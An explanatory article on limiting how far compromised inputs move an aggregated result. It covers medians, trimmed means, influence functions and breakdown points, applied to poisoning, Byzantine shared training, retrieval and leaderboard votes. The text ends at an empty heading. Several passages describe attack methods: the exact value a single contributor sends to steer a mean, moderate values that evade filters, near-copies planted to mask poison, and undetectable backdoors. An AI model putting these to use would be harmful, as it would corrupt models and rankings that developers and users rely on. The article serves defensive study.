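# Limiting how far one compromised input can move an AI system's decision

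## What it means to limit one input's effect

Many AI systems produce a result by combining inputs that their operators did not make and cannot fully check. A language model learns from web pages written by strangers, a search assistant answers from whatever documents it has fetched, and a lender's software merges scores from several companies. An aggregation rule is a function that turns many inputs into one result, such as an average or a majority vote. Robust statistics, a field that took shape in the 1960s, studies how far a few bad values can move that result. Computer security also considers an attacker who controls one or a few inputs and picks the values that do the most damage. A rule limits an input's effect if the result can shift by at most a known amount, whatever value that input takes.

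### Nine scores and one replacement

Suppose nine sources each score the risk of a loan from 0 to 100, and the lender refuses the loan if the combined score is 50 or more. The scores are 40, 42, 44, 45, 46, 47, 49, 50 and 51. Their mean is 46, so the lender grants the loan. Now an attacker takes over the source that gave 40 and reports 100 instead. The mean rises to 52.7 and the lender refuses the loan, although the other eight scores have not changed.

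The attacker did not need a score as extreme as 100. For the mean to be 50, the nine scores must add up to 450, and the eight honest ones add up to 374, so a score of 76 is enough. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that whoever controls one term of a weighted sum, and knows the other terms, can make the sum equal any target. For a plain average of n inputs, the value to send is n times the target minus the sum of the others. Changing the weights does not help unless the attacker's weight is zero, and setting it to zero deliberately requires knowing who the attacker is. The loan scale gives a little protection that inputs with no upper limit lack, because it stops at 100 and one source can therefore shift the mean by at most 11.1 points.

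The median is the middle value once the scores are in order. (With an even number of scores, any point between the two middle ones qualifies, and most software takes the midpoint.) Here the median is 46 before the attack and 47 after it. It would still be 47 if the attacker's report had been 1,000 instead of 100. The lecture notes *M-estimates and robust location estimates* (2003) point out that increasing the largest of three or more values doesn't change the median but can change the mean a lot.

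Two other rules are common. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values from each end of the ordered list and averages the rest. A majority vote takes a verdict rather than a number from each source, and the verdict with more than half the votes wins. The table applies all four rules to the loan. The trimmed mean drops one score from each end, and in the majority vote, a source votes to refuse if its score is 50 or more.

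| Rule | Honest scores | After 100 replaces 40 | Decision after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 46 | 52.7 | Refuse |
| Median | 46 | 47 | Grant |
| Trimmed mean | 46.1 | 47.4 | Grant |
| Majority vote | 2 of 9 to refuse | 3 of 9 to refuse | Grant |

The median and the vote agree because the median of nine scores is 50 or more exactly when at least five of the scores are. Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician, recommended the median for much the same reason. *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* recounts his examples of a jury setting damages and a committee setting a grant. A majority will think any figure other than the median is too high or too low. *Statistical Investigations* quotes him as saying that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness".

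American mortgage lending uses a median of this kind. For loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy from lenders, their *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026) describes the usual calculation, which takes the middle of three credit bureaus' scores for each borrower and then the lowest of those figures among the loan's borrowers. In a worked case from Fannie Mae's *Determining the Credit Score for a Mortgage Loan* (2025), scores of 590, 605 and 648 give 605. (High scores are good here, unlike in the risk example.) If the third bureau had reported 848 by mistake, the middle score would still be 605, but the average would have risen from 614 to 681. The step across borrowers doesn't limit a low input in this way, because the minimum falls as far as the lowest figure does. For a borrower with only two bureau scores, the rule takes the lower one,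 so a single bureau's error can reduce the figure for the whole loan.

### Where untrusted inputs come in

Training examples are the oldest target. Poisoning means planting compromised inputs in training data or in a document collection, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. That attack targeted software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. A later attack on spam filters used "spam" emails full of words from legitimate mail, so that the filter learned to block legitimate mail too. Datasets have since grown to include much of the public web, and NIST warns that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

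Shared training opens a more direct route, because contributors send changes to the model itself. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter language model over ordinary internet connections, and anyone with the hardware could join or leave without approval. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day open run in which 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model. Open participation on this scale is recent. The older worry was that faulty machines in a company's own data centre might send bad changes, and now strangers can send them too.

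Other inputs arrive after training. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers from documents fetched for the question, so anyone who can publish a web page may be able to supply one. Models also take answers from each other. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) studies groups of language-model agents that exchange answers until they agree. An honest agent cannot tell from the messages alone which neighbours are faulty. In the paper's method, each agent makes its own assessment of the answers it receives and ignores the sender's reported confidence, because a faulty sender can fake it.

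### How gradients train a model

A model is a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the model's outputs are on some examples, and the gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, then repeats the step with fresh examples a great many times. If the gradient for one parameter is 3 and the step size is 0.01, the parameter falls by 0.03. In shared training, a server sends the current parameters to n contributors, each contributor returns a gradient computed on its own data, and the server applies

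xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

where xₜ is the list of parameters in round t, γₜ is the step size, V₁ to Vₙ are the contributors' gradients and F is the aggregation rule.

F has usually been the mean, so a single contributor who knows the other gradients can choose the step, by the same argument that produced the 76. Training on one machine also uses a mean, because a batch's gradient is normally the average of its examples' gradients. An attacker has less control there, because someone who plants a training example chooses only its text or label, and the gradient depends on both that choice and the model's current state.

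### What the attacker may do

In the standard threat model, the attacker controls up to k of the n inputs and can set them to any values. The attacker knows the aggregation rule, sees the honest inputs before choosing, and can coordinate all k values. The attacker cannot alter the honest inputs or tamper with the machine that combines them.

Distributed computing and robust statistics make nearly the same assumptions about an attacker. In distributed computing, a participant that may behave arbitrarily is called Byzantine. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable but that Byzantine workers have full knowledge of the system, including the other workers' gradients. Two recent papers on shared training, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) and *ProDiGy* (2025), also assume fully informed, colluding attackers. *ProDiGy* states the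 usual condition that fewer than half of the participants are malicious. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) formally defines the statistical counterpart, the strong contamination model, in which an adversary inspects the sample and replaces up to a given share of its points with arbitrary ones.

Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, contrasts this with the statistician Peter Huber's older model, in which the adversary can only add points and does not see the sample first. In the loan example, adding a tenth score of 100 raises the mean to 51.4. Replacing the 40 with 100 raises it to 52.7, because the replacement also removes a low honest score.

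It seems right to assume an attacker who knows everything, as the severe model does, because a guarantee against that attacker also covers every attacker who knows less, and it still holds if the defence is published. Few real attackers see every honest input, however, and NIST calls attacks by outsiders with minimal knowledge the most practical kind. The same reasoning doesn't justify the choice of k, which is an assumption about the world that can't be inferred from the nine scores. That assumption can be badly wrong if one party secretly controls many inputs.

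### Detecting bad inputs and bounding their effect

"Robust" can mean that a system detects bad inputs, that it has withstood the attacks people have tried on it, or that no attack within the threat model can move its result beyond a stated limit. Evidence for one of these properties is often poor evidence for another.

Detection can catch an extreme score but miss moderate ones. Any sensible filter would catch a score of 100 among scores in the forties and low fifties. But an attacker with two sources can replace the 40 and the 42 with 58 and 60. The mean is then exactly 50, so the lender refuses, and neither score looks much stranger than one from a pessimistic but honest assessor. A filter strict enough to remove them will eventually remove honest scores too.

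Limiting the damage also doesn't require detection. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) starts from an earlier proof that an adversary can plant a backdoor, a means of covertly controlling a model's behaviour, so well that the model is computationally indistinguishable from a clean one. The defender can still sometimes remove or weaken the backdoor. One of the paper's techniques removes every backdoor if the correct labels are close to a function with a particular mathematical structure. The median is a simpler example of the same idea, because it holds the loan score down without identifying the bad source.

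Performance against known attacks is the easiest thing to measure, but the results date quickly. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), filters for suspicious training data stopped every existing attack in the experiments, then failed against new attacks designed to evade them. According to NIST, many machine learning defences still rest on this kind of evidence, and people adopt them because they appear to work. Defenders can learn something about today's attackers from such evidence, but they cannot use it to support a claim about all attacks.

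A bound covers every attack within the threat model. If one of the nine loan scores is compromised, the median stays between 45 and 47, because replacing one score can shift the middle of the list by only one place. More generally, Blanchard and colleagues observe that the median always lies between two honest values if most values are honest.

Compromised inputs can still shift a result when their effect is bounded. Kamath gives a guarantee for the median when the honest data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and an attacker replaces a share η of the n data points, with η below one third. With probability at least 95%, the distance between the median and the true mean is at most a constant times (1/√n + η). Collecting more data shrinks the first term but not the second, and no other rule improves on this bound by more than a constant factor. A bound on the score protects the decision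 only if the honest result is far enough from the threshold, so it also helps to know the decision's flip count, the smallest number of compromised inputs that can change it.

Working systems mix these approaches. For detection, a validator in the *Covenant-72B* run tested a sample of contributors' updates on small batches of data to see whether each one lowered the loss, then used the results to help choose whose updates to include. Lidin and colleagues also rescaled the updates relative to their median size, so that no participant could dominate by sending a very large one. This is closer to a bound. If no update is longer than M, replacing one of R updates moves their average by at most 2M/R, though the attacker still chooses the direction.

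### When the extreme input is right

When every input is honest, limiting each one's effect by using the median instead of the mean usually makes the result less precise. *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* calls it "well-known" that the median has a larger probable error than the mean, and notes that this had discouraged people from using the median on carefully recorded observations. More data can make up for the lost precision.

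The scores after the replacement were 42, 44, 45, 46, 47, 49, 50, 51 and 100. The same scores could occur without an attacker if the ninth source reported 100 because it alone had discovered that the applicant's payslips were forged. Refusing the loan would then be the right decision. The lender would refuse it using the mean, which is 52.7, but grant it using the median, which is still 47. No formula that uses only these nine scores can give the right decision in both cases, because it would give the same answer each time. The lender would need other information to tell the cases apart.

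## Influence functions and the effect of one small change

Replacing 40 with 100 shows what one false score does to nine particular honest ones. An influence function gives the effect of every possible false value at once, for a whole distribution of honest data. The statistician Frank Hampel developed the idea in a PhD thesis of 1968. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, defines it as

IF(x) = lim (ε → 0) [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

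Here F is the distribution of the honest inputs and T is the aggregation rule, so T(F) is the rule's result on honest data alone. The distribution δₓ has all its weight on the value x, so in the mixture (1 − ε)F + εδₓ, a share ε of the inputs equals x and the rest are honest. The numerator is the shift in the result, and dividing by ε gives the shift per unit of contamination. Letting ε shrink to zero makes IF(x) a derivative, the rate at which the result starts to move when a few inputs take the value x.

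An attacker would choose the x that moves the result most. The gross-error sensitivity, written γ*, is the largest absolute value of IF(x) over all x. Loh shows that when a small share ε of the data is bad, the worst possible shift is about ε × γ*. If γ* is infinite, this estimate sets no limit.

### The mean, the median and the trimmed mean

If the honest mean is μ, the mixture has mean (1 − ε)μ + εx. Subtracting μ leaves ε(x − μ), and dividing by ε gives the mean's influence function, IF(x) = x − μ. This grows without limit as x does, so the mean's gross-error sensitivity is infinite. The nine honest loan scores have a mean of 46, so a score of 100 has an influence of 54. Adding it as a tenth score makes ε one tenth and raises the mean by 5.4 to 51.4, as in the earlier example.

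The median takes a little more work. Suppose x lies above the honest median m. The new median, mₑ, must have half of the mixture below it, and all of that half is honest, so (1 − ε)F(mₑ) = ½, where F(mₑ) is the share of honest inputs below mₑ. Solving gives F(mₑ) = 1/(2(1 − ε)), or about ½ + ε/2. The median therefore has to climb past a further ε/2 of the honest inputs. If their density at the median is f(m), that takes a distance of ε/(2f(m)), and dividing by ε gives

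IF(x) = 1/(2f(m)) for x above m, and −1/(2f(m)) for x below m

However large x is, its influence on the median depends only on which side of the median it falls. A standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) has a density of 0.399 at its centre, so the median's influence is ±1.253. Loh gives a theorem that no rule in a broad family has a smaller gross-error sensitivity than the median if the honest data have a symmetric and suitably well-behaved distribution.

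A 10% trimmed mean discards the lowest and highest tenths of the inputs and averages the middle 80%. A huge value can still change the result even though the rule discards it, because it takes up room in the top tenth and pushes an honest value into the average. In the loan example, the trimmed mean of the nine honest scores left out 40 and 51 and averaged the other seven. After 100 replaced 40, it left out 42 and 100. The average therefore included 51 instead of 42, and rose from 46.1 to 47.4.

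With standard normal inputs, the cut-offs lie at ±1.28. Suppose a share ε of the inputs now has a value x far above the upper cut-off. Honest inputs making up about 0.9ε of the data, with values near 1.28, then enter the average at the top, and about 0.1ε, with values near −1.28, leave it at the bottom. Together these changes raise the total by 1.28ε. The rule keeps 0.8 of the data, so the average rises by 1.28ε/0.8 = 1.60ε. The influence is therefore 1.60, however large x becomes. If x lies between the cut-offs, the influence is x/0.8.

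| Value of the input | Mean | 10% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.60 | 1.25 |

A statistic that limits the influence of extreme values can still be sensitive to ordinary ones. An unremarkable input of 0.5 moves the median two and a half times as fast as it moves the mean. An input of 100 would move the median no faster than 0.5 does, so an attacker facing a median gains nothing by sending a value that looks strange.

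All of these figures are slopes at ε = 0, so they approximate the true effect less well as ε grows. Loh gives the exact worst-case shift for the median of standard normal data. With 5% of the data bad, the shift is 0.066, close to the 0.063 that the influence function predicts. With 25% bad it is 0.43 against a prediction of 0.31, and with 40% bad it is 0.97 against 0.50. The prediction underestimates the shift each time. Loh repeats a rule of thumb from a textbook by Hampel and others that the linear estimate is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point (the share of bad data at which a rule fails completely) and usable up to half of it. For the median, half of the breakdown point is 25%, where the estimate is already more than a quarter too low.

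### Influence in a trained model

A trained model is also the output of a rule applied to many inputs, so a training example has an influence on it in the same sense. Koh and Liang brought the method to machine learning in 2017. They wanted to know how the loss on some test example would have differed if one training example had been missing. Retraining the model without each example in turn would answer that, but nobody can afford to do so for millions of examples. The influence estimate replaces the retraining with a formula, which Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, write in this form:

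change in loss on z_test ≈ (1/N) · ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

N is the number of training examples, z is the example to remove, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives with an entry for each pair of parameters. Each entry is the rate at which the gradient for one parameter changes as the other moves.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. At the end of successful training, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Removing z upsets that balance by 1/N of its gradient, ∇L(z). Multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, gives the change in parameters that would restore the balance, which is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying by ∇L(z_test) and summing over the parameters then gives the resulting change in the test loss. If the two gradients point the same way, training on z helped with the test example,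 so removing z raises the test loss.

The mean is a special case of this formula. Training a model with one parameter θ and the loss ½(x − θ)² sets θ to the mean, μ. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for an input x is θ − x, so giving x a little extra weight moves θ at the rate x − μ, as before. A single input can also have unlimited influence on larger models unless something in their training prevents it, because the formula sets no upper limit on ∇L(z).

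Using the formula on a large model requires several approximations. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store, let alone invert, so researchers work with simplified versions. Because the Hessian of a neural network often has no inverse, they also usually add a small constant to the diagonal, which is called damping.

### How well the estimates match retraining

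The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large parameters meets both conditions. Bae and colleagues found that the estimates agreed well with retraining for this model but poorly for neural networks. Basu and colleagues had already called the estimates "fragile" and "erroneous" for the same reason.

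Bae and colleagues then measured the sources of the disagreement between the formula and retraining. Three differences accounted for most of it on every task. Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the formula describes a small change to a trained model. Damping holds the parameters near their current values, which retraining does not do. Developers also normally stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so a retrained model differs partly because it has had more training, regardless of which example was removed. The straight-line approximation and the approximate inversion of the Hessian added errors too, but for most networks these were at least ten times smaller.

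This led Bae and colleagues to reinterpret the formula. They define the proximal Bregman response function as the result of removing an example's contribution while penalising changes in the model's parameters and predictions. Influence estimates for neural networks match this function closely, so on this view the formula is accurate, but it doesn't estimate the effect of retraining without the example. That seems a fair defence when the aim is to find mislabelled or unusually influential examples, since an example that strongly affects the finished model is worth checking. It is less help after a poisoning attack, when the operator wants to know what the model would have been like if it had been trained without the planted examples.

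Retraining is also a noisy standard to measure against. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) tested a related method that follows an example's effect through the steps of training. When single examples were removed from a small network's training data, predicted and actual results were almost uncorrelated, because random differences between training runs swamped the effect. Averaging over many runs restored the correlation. A single example can therefore have a real average effect that retraining the model once would not show.

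Work on language models mostly accepts the weaker interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) aimed to estimate Bae and colleagues' response function. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) interprets a score as the response of a model's grammatical preferences to extra weight on a sentence, not as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without that sentence. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the original form of influence functions as performing poorly in practice.

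Researchers still test influence scores against retraining, but usually on large groups of examples. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses results from GPT-2 models trained on 100 subsets, each containing half of a text collection. For each subset, it adds up the influence scores of the retained examples and checks whether the totals correctly rank the retrained models' losses. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) explains that this test, the linear datamodelling score, assumes that the effects of examples are additive. Because the test measures only order, a method could do well on it while getting every effect wrong by a factor of ten. The test also uses random halves of a dataset, which are very different from the handful of documents an attacker would choose.

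In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to what someone investigating a model needs. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained a second set without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. Where only the full model had learned the pattern or fact, they counted how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed group. To get their results, they had to compare each correct test sentence with an incorrect version of it.

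For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten came from that group. The figure was at most 51% for two other patterns, 30% for reflexives such as "himself", and 35% for facts. Keyword search scored 100% on reflexives. Some apparent misses were reasonable, because "the boy hurt his knee" may well help a model with "the boy hurt himself". But for facts, most of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, for example Paris without France.

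The experiment tests only whether influence scores find relevant text, so it doesn't show how well they predict a retrained model's loss. Its retraining results do suggest why such predictions are hard. Removing the sentences that supported a set of facts lowered accuracy on those facts only from 18.8% to 15.1% in one collection and from 20.5% to 17.3% in another, so the models had often learned the answer, or a good guess at it, from elsewhere. Influence scores for language models can produce a useful list of suspect documents, but this evidence doesn't justify relying on them to determine the effect of one poisoned document.

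### Dropping the most influential data

Influence scores have a more dependable use in simpler analyses, where refitting takes seconds. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) ask whether removing a very small part of a dataset could reverse a study's conclusion. Trying every subset is impractical because there are more than a billion ways to choose just 4 points from 400, and testing them all at one second each would take over 33 years.

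The audit gives every data point a weight of 1 and computes how fast the result would change if that weight changed. This rate is the point's influence score. The audit sorts the scores and adds up the largest ones in the desired direction, up to some limit such as 1% of the data. The sum approximates how far the result would move if those points were removed. The analyst then deletes them and repeats the original analysis. If the conclusion changes, this proves that it was fragile, even if the approximation used to pick the points was rough.

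One of their cases is a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. Access to credit appeared to lower business profit by $4.55 per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40, as that household's influence score had predicted. The first estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the change of sign is less alarming than it sounds. Removing 15 households had a more serious effect, producing a statistically significant gain of $7.03 with a standard error of 2.55. Other results they examined held when 5% or even 10% of the data was removed.

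A larger sample does not fix this kind of fragility. When influence scores follow a normal distribution, removing the most damaging 1% of the points moves a result by about 0.027 times the scores' spread (suitably scaled), whatever the sample size. The standard error is that spread divided by the square root of the sample size, so the shift is about 2.7 standard errors with 10,000 points and about 27 with a million. The same is true of Kamath's bound for the median. A large effect relative to the spread protects a conclusion in the audit. Broderick and colleagues stress that a result can be fragile even if the statistical model is correct and the data contain no gross outliers.

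### Two votes in a ranking of language models

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the audit to public rankings of AI systems. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of them, users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a score θᵢ and assumes that

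probability that i beats j = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

A fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Each vote pulls on the scores in proportion to the gap between the actual outcome and the probability the scores gave it. An upset therefore pulls much harder than an expected win. For a pair of models, the audit finds the votes that most influence the difference between their scores, deletes them and fits the scores again.

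Deleting two votes out of 57,477 changed which model came first. The top two were both preview versions of GPT-4, and in each deleted vote one of them had lost to a far weaker model. Huang and colleagues used a later model, GPT-5.1, to compare the answers, and its judgments differed from the human votes both times. The votes might have been careless, but they could also have come from a sincere user with unusual tastes. They predate several generations of models, so they are evidence about this kind of ranking and not about which model leads today.

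| Ranking | Comparisons | Deleted to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by language models | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

MT-bench was the most robust, which Huang and colleagues suggest is because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and skilled annotators. The margin between the leaders also matters. When they removed every comparison involving the second-placed model on Chatbot Arena, the number of votes they had to delete to change first place rose from 2 to 38. Even under the site's alternative method, which lets models share a rank when their confidence intervals overlap, deleting 29 votes still changed the group in first place.

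Losing random votes is far less dangerous than losing chosen ones. In 100 trials that each deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the leader kept first place 77 times. Averaging over random deletions would therefore have given little warning about the two votes. Attackers usually can't delete other people's votes, but they can cast their own. Huang and colleagues cite an attack in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking.

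### Points that mask one another

The audit can prove that a result is fragile but not that it is sound, because adding up single influences assumes that each point would matter as much after the others had gone. That assumption fails in what statisticians call masking, where several points support the same false conclusion and removing any one of them leaves the rest to support it.

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author as the ranking study, includes some simple examples that use straight-line fits. In one, 1,000 points follow a line with a slope of about −1, and 10 more sit together far to the right. The line fitted to all 1,010 points has a slope of 0.52, but without those 10 the slope is −0.99. When used to find the 10 most damaging points, the audit picked a mixture from both groups and predicted that removing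 them would not change the slope's sign, which proved correct. Calculating the exact effect of removing each point on its own did no better, because the other nine outliers still kept the slope positive.

Influence scores can miss even a single point if it is extreme enough. In an example from the same paper, one outlier sits at one million on both axes, alongside 1,000 ordinary points. The fitted line passes almost exactly through the outlier, so the error there is almost zero. In this kind of fit, a point's influence score is its error multiplied by a term for its position, and that term also shrinks as the point moves away. The outlier therefore has an influence score close to zero even though it determines the slope. An exact refit that leaves out each point in turn does catch this outlier.

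A slower, greedy method handled groups of points better. It removes the single most damaging point, refits the line and repeats, so points hidden at first can show up later. With exact refitting, it passed every test in the paper. However, Moitra and Rohatgi had already constructed datasets that defeat greedy methods, and the paper adds similar ones. It treats them as artificial and reports finding no realistic failure of the exact version. That is reassuring for an economist with survey data, but much less so when an attacker may have supplied some of the data, because an attacker can construct artificial cases. The attacker could easily cause masking by planting several near-copies of one poisoned document.

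The numbers in the ranking study are therefore upper limits on how many votes are needed. Two votes are enough on Chatbot Arena and 92 are enough on MT-bench, but the audit might have missed a smaller set that would also be enough on MT-bench.

### From a local measurement to a guarantee

Hampel's gross-error sensitivity covers every value that an input could take. The scores in the audit and in trained models cover only data already in the set, and they describe small changes around one fit. Broderick and colleagues draw the same distinction, presenting gross-error sensitivity as a tool for designing rules that withstand arbitrary changes and their own metric as a check on a completed analysis. A training set whose examples all have low influence scores may still be vulnerable to an example that an attacker has not yet written.

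A guarantee has to come from how the rule treats an input, whatever that input is. The mean is the point where the signed distances to the inputs add up to zero, so an input's pull grows with its distance, without limit. The median balances the number of inputs above it against the number below, so each input pulls with a strength of one at any distance, and k compromised inputs have a total pull of at most k. This limit holds for three compromised inputs as well as for an infinitesimal share. Under Huber's rule, the pull grows up to a chosen distance and then stays constant. The nearest equivalent in model training is to cap the length of each example's gradient before averaging. Certificates for training data limit the effect of each example differently, by letting it affect only one of many separate models.

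How far one compromised input can move the result depends on the honest inputs as well as on the cap on its pull. The median's influence is 1/(2f(m)), where f(m) is the density of honest values at the median m, so it is large when few honest values lie near the middle. Suppose five of the nine sources gave the loan a risk score of 20 and the other four gave it 80. The median would be 20. If an attacker took over one of the five and reported 80, the median would jump to 80, and the lender would refuse the loan.

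## Breakdown points and how many bad inputs a rule survives

An influence function measures how fast a result begins to change when a tiny share of the inputs is corrupted, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker who controls a third of them can do. Loh repeats Huber's 1972 comparison of a statistical rule to a bridge. The influence function describes how the bridge responds to a tiny disturbance, and the breakdown point is how large a disturbance must be to bring it down.

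### The smallest share that breaks a rule

Hampel introduced the breakdown point in 1968 for whole distributions of data. In 1983 David Donoho and Huber published a simpler version for a fixed number of inputs, which Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, write in essentially this form:

breakdown point of T at x = (1/n) · min { k : sup |T(y) − T(x)| = ∞ }

Here x is the list of n honest inputs, T is the aggregation rule, and y is any list that differs from x in at most k places. The "sup" is the largest shift that such a list can cause. The formula gives the smallest k for which that shift has no limit, as a share of n.

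One compromised input is enough to break the mean, because whoever controls it can set the result to any value. The mean of n inputs therefore has a breakdown point of 1/n.

A trimmed mean that drops g values from each end survives g compromised inputs. At most g values can then lie above the largest honest input, and the rule drops all of them. The same holds at the low end, so every value in the average lies within the honest range. If the attacker sends g + 1 enormous values, one of them gets into the average. The breakdown point is therefore (g + 1)/n, which is 2/9 for the loan rule that drops one score from each end.

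When n is odd, the median of n inputs is the value in position (n + 1)/2 after sorting. It stays within the range of the honest inputs as long as most inputs are honest, but an attacker who controls (n + 1)/2 of them can move it to any value. When n is even, controlling half the inputs is enough, because the median is the average of the two middle values and the attacker can control one of them. In both cases, the breakdown point is ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. For nine scores, it is 5/9.

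A set of lecture notes, *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), works out the other positions in the ordered list. The value in position j breaks down with j or n − j + 1 compromised inputs, whichever is smaller, so the minimum and the maximum each break down with one. (These notes and Loh count the largest number of bad inputs a rule survives, not the smallest number that breaks it. By that count the mean has a breakdown point of 0 and the median of nine has 4/9.)

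### Why the limit is about one half

A rule is translation-equivariant if adding the same amount to every input adds that amount to the result. The mean, the trimmed mean and the median all have this property. No translation-equivariant rule has a breakdown point above ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, a result that Rousseeuw (2005), in *Discussion of “Breakdown and Groups” by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, traces to Donoho's 1982 work. The short proof below follows Oja (2005), a separate comment with the same title.

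1. Take an even number of honest inputs, n = 2k, and any large number c.
2. Make list A by adding c to each of the first k inputs and leaving the rest alone.
3. Make list B by subtracting c from each of the last k inputs and leaving the rest alone.
4. Every value in A is now exactly c more than the value in the same position in B, so equivariance requires T(A) = T(B) + c.
5. Since T(A) and T(B) are c apart, at least one of them is c/2 or more away from the honest result T(x).
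6. An attacker can produce either list by changing k inputs, and can make c as large as they like. Half the inputs therefore break the rule.

When n is odd, one list changes (n + 1)/2 inputs and the other changes (n − 1)/2, and the rest of the argument is the same.

Suppose six inputs are 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1001.5, 1001.8 and 1001.3. The three large values could be honest and the three small ones planted, or the other way round, and the numbers alone give no way to tell. Davies and Gather take a list like this one and change a single value, here 1001.5 to 1001.51. The two halves are then no longer shifted copies of each other, so the proof does not cover the new list, and they say it is easy to design an equivariant rule that survives it. The median still fails on it. They conclude that equivariance alone does not explain why a breakdown point of one half describes the median so well, and they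 call the connection between equivariance and breakdown point fragile.

Rousseeuw was not convinced. Breakdown is a worst-case idea, so one bad list is enough. The median also cannot change by more than 0.01 when each input moves by at most 0.01. His answer seems right when there is an attacker, because an attacker who can see the honest inputs can copy them exactly.

### Rules that never break down

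Without equivariance, a rule can easily have a breakdown point of 1, the highest possible value. A lender could ignore all nine sources and record a score of 46 for every applicant, and no attacker could move that score. Oja calls such a rule "stupid", and *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (2020) describes it as "completely useless".

Davies and Gather give a less obvious example. They fit the slope of a line through the origin by ordinary least squares, then cut the answer off at −n and n, where n is the number of data points. With enough clean data, the cut-off has no effect and the rule finds the right slope. Its breakdown point is 1 because the answer always stays in that range, yet a single bad point can move it to −n or n. They argue that comparing breakdown points seems useful only among equivariant rules.

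The loan scores have the same problem, and they are not a contrived example. They range from 0 to 100, so their mean cannot go to infinity and, strictly by the definition, never breaks down. The figures of 1/9, 2/9 and 5/9 are all calculated as if the scale had no limits.

In his *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), Hampel disputes that equivariance is essential and points out that his definition never mentioned it. He had been thinking of correlations, which always lie between −1 and 1. "Different needs require different definitions", he writes, and he wanted a flexible tool that people would adapt to each problem. He concedes that breakdown points without equivariance had not become popular. Yves-Laurent Grize's unpublished 1978 thesis may help explain why. Grize calculated breakdown points for three measures of rank correlation and got 0.29, 0.25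 and 0.21 in one situation, while for some other distributions two of the three had a breakdown point of 1. Hampel admits that he was disappointed at first.

Other definitions of breakdown are based directly on the loss of information. Oja describes one by Genton and Lucas, under which a rule breaks down when different honest data no longer lead to different results. His example is the classical skewness statistic, which measures how lopsided a set of data is. If one of n inputs grows without limit, the statistic approaches (n − 2)²/(n − 1). For nine inputs that limit is 6.125 whatever the other eight are, so the result stays finite but contains no information about the honest data.

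The breakdown point can also depend on the data. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) uses the median absolute deviation as an example. It measures spread as the median distance of the inputs from their own median. If eleven inputs all have different values, it takes five bad ones to break it. But in one of the paper's lists, five of the eleven values are 1.3, and changing one other value to 1.3 makes the measured spread zero, which counts as breakdown for a measure of spread. A filter that rejected any input more than a few of these deviations from the median would then reject everything except 1.3.

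Hampel's view is more useful for AI systems because many of their outputs are labels, votes or scores on a fixed scale. For these outputs, the definition of breakdown has to start from the change that would do harm.

### Counting the inputs that flip a decision

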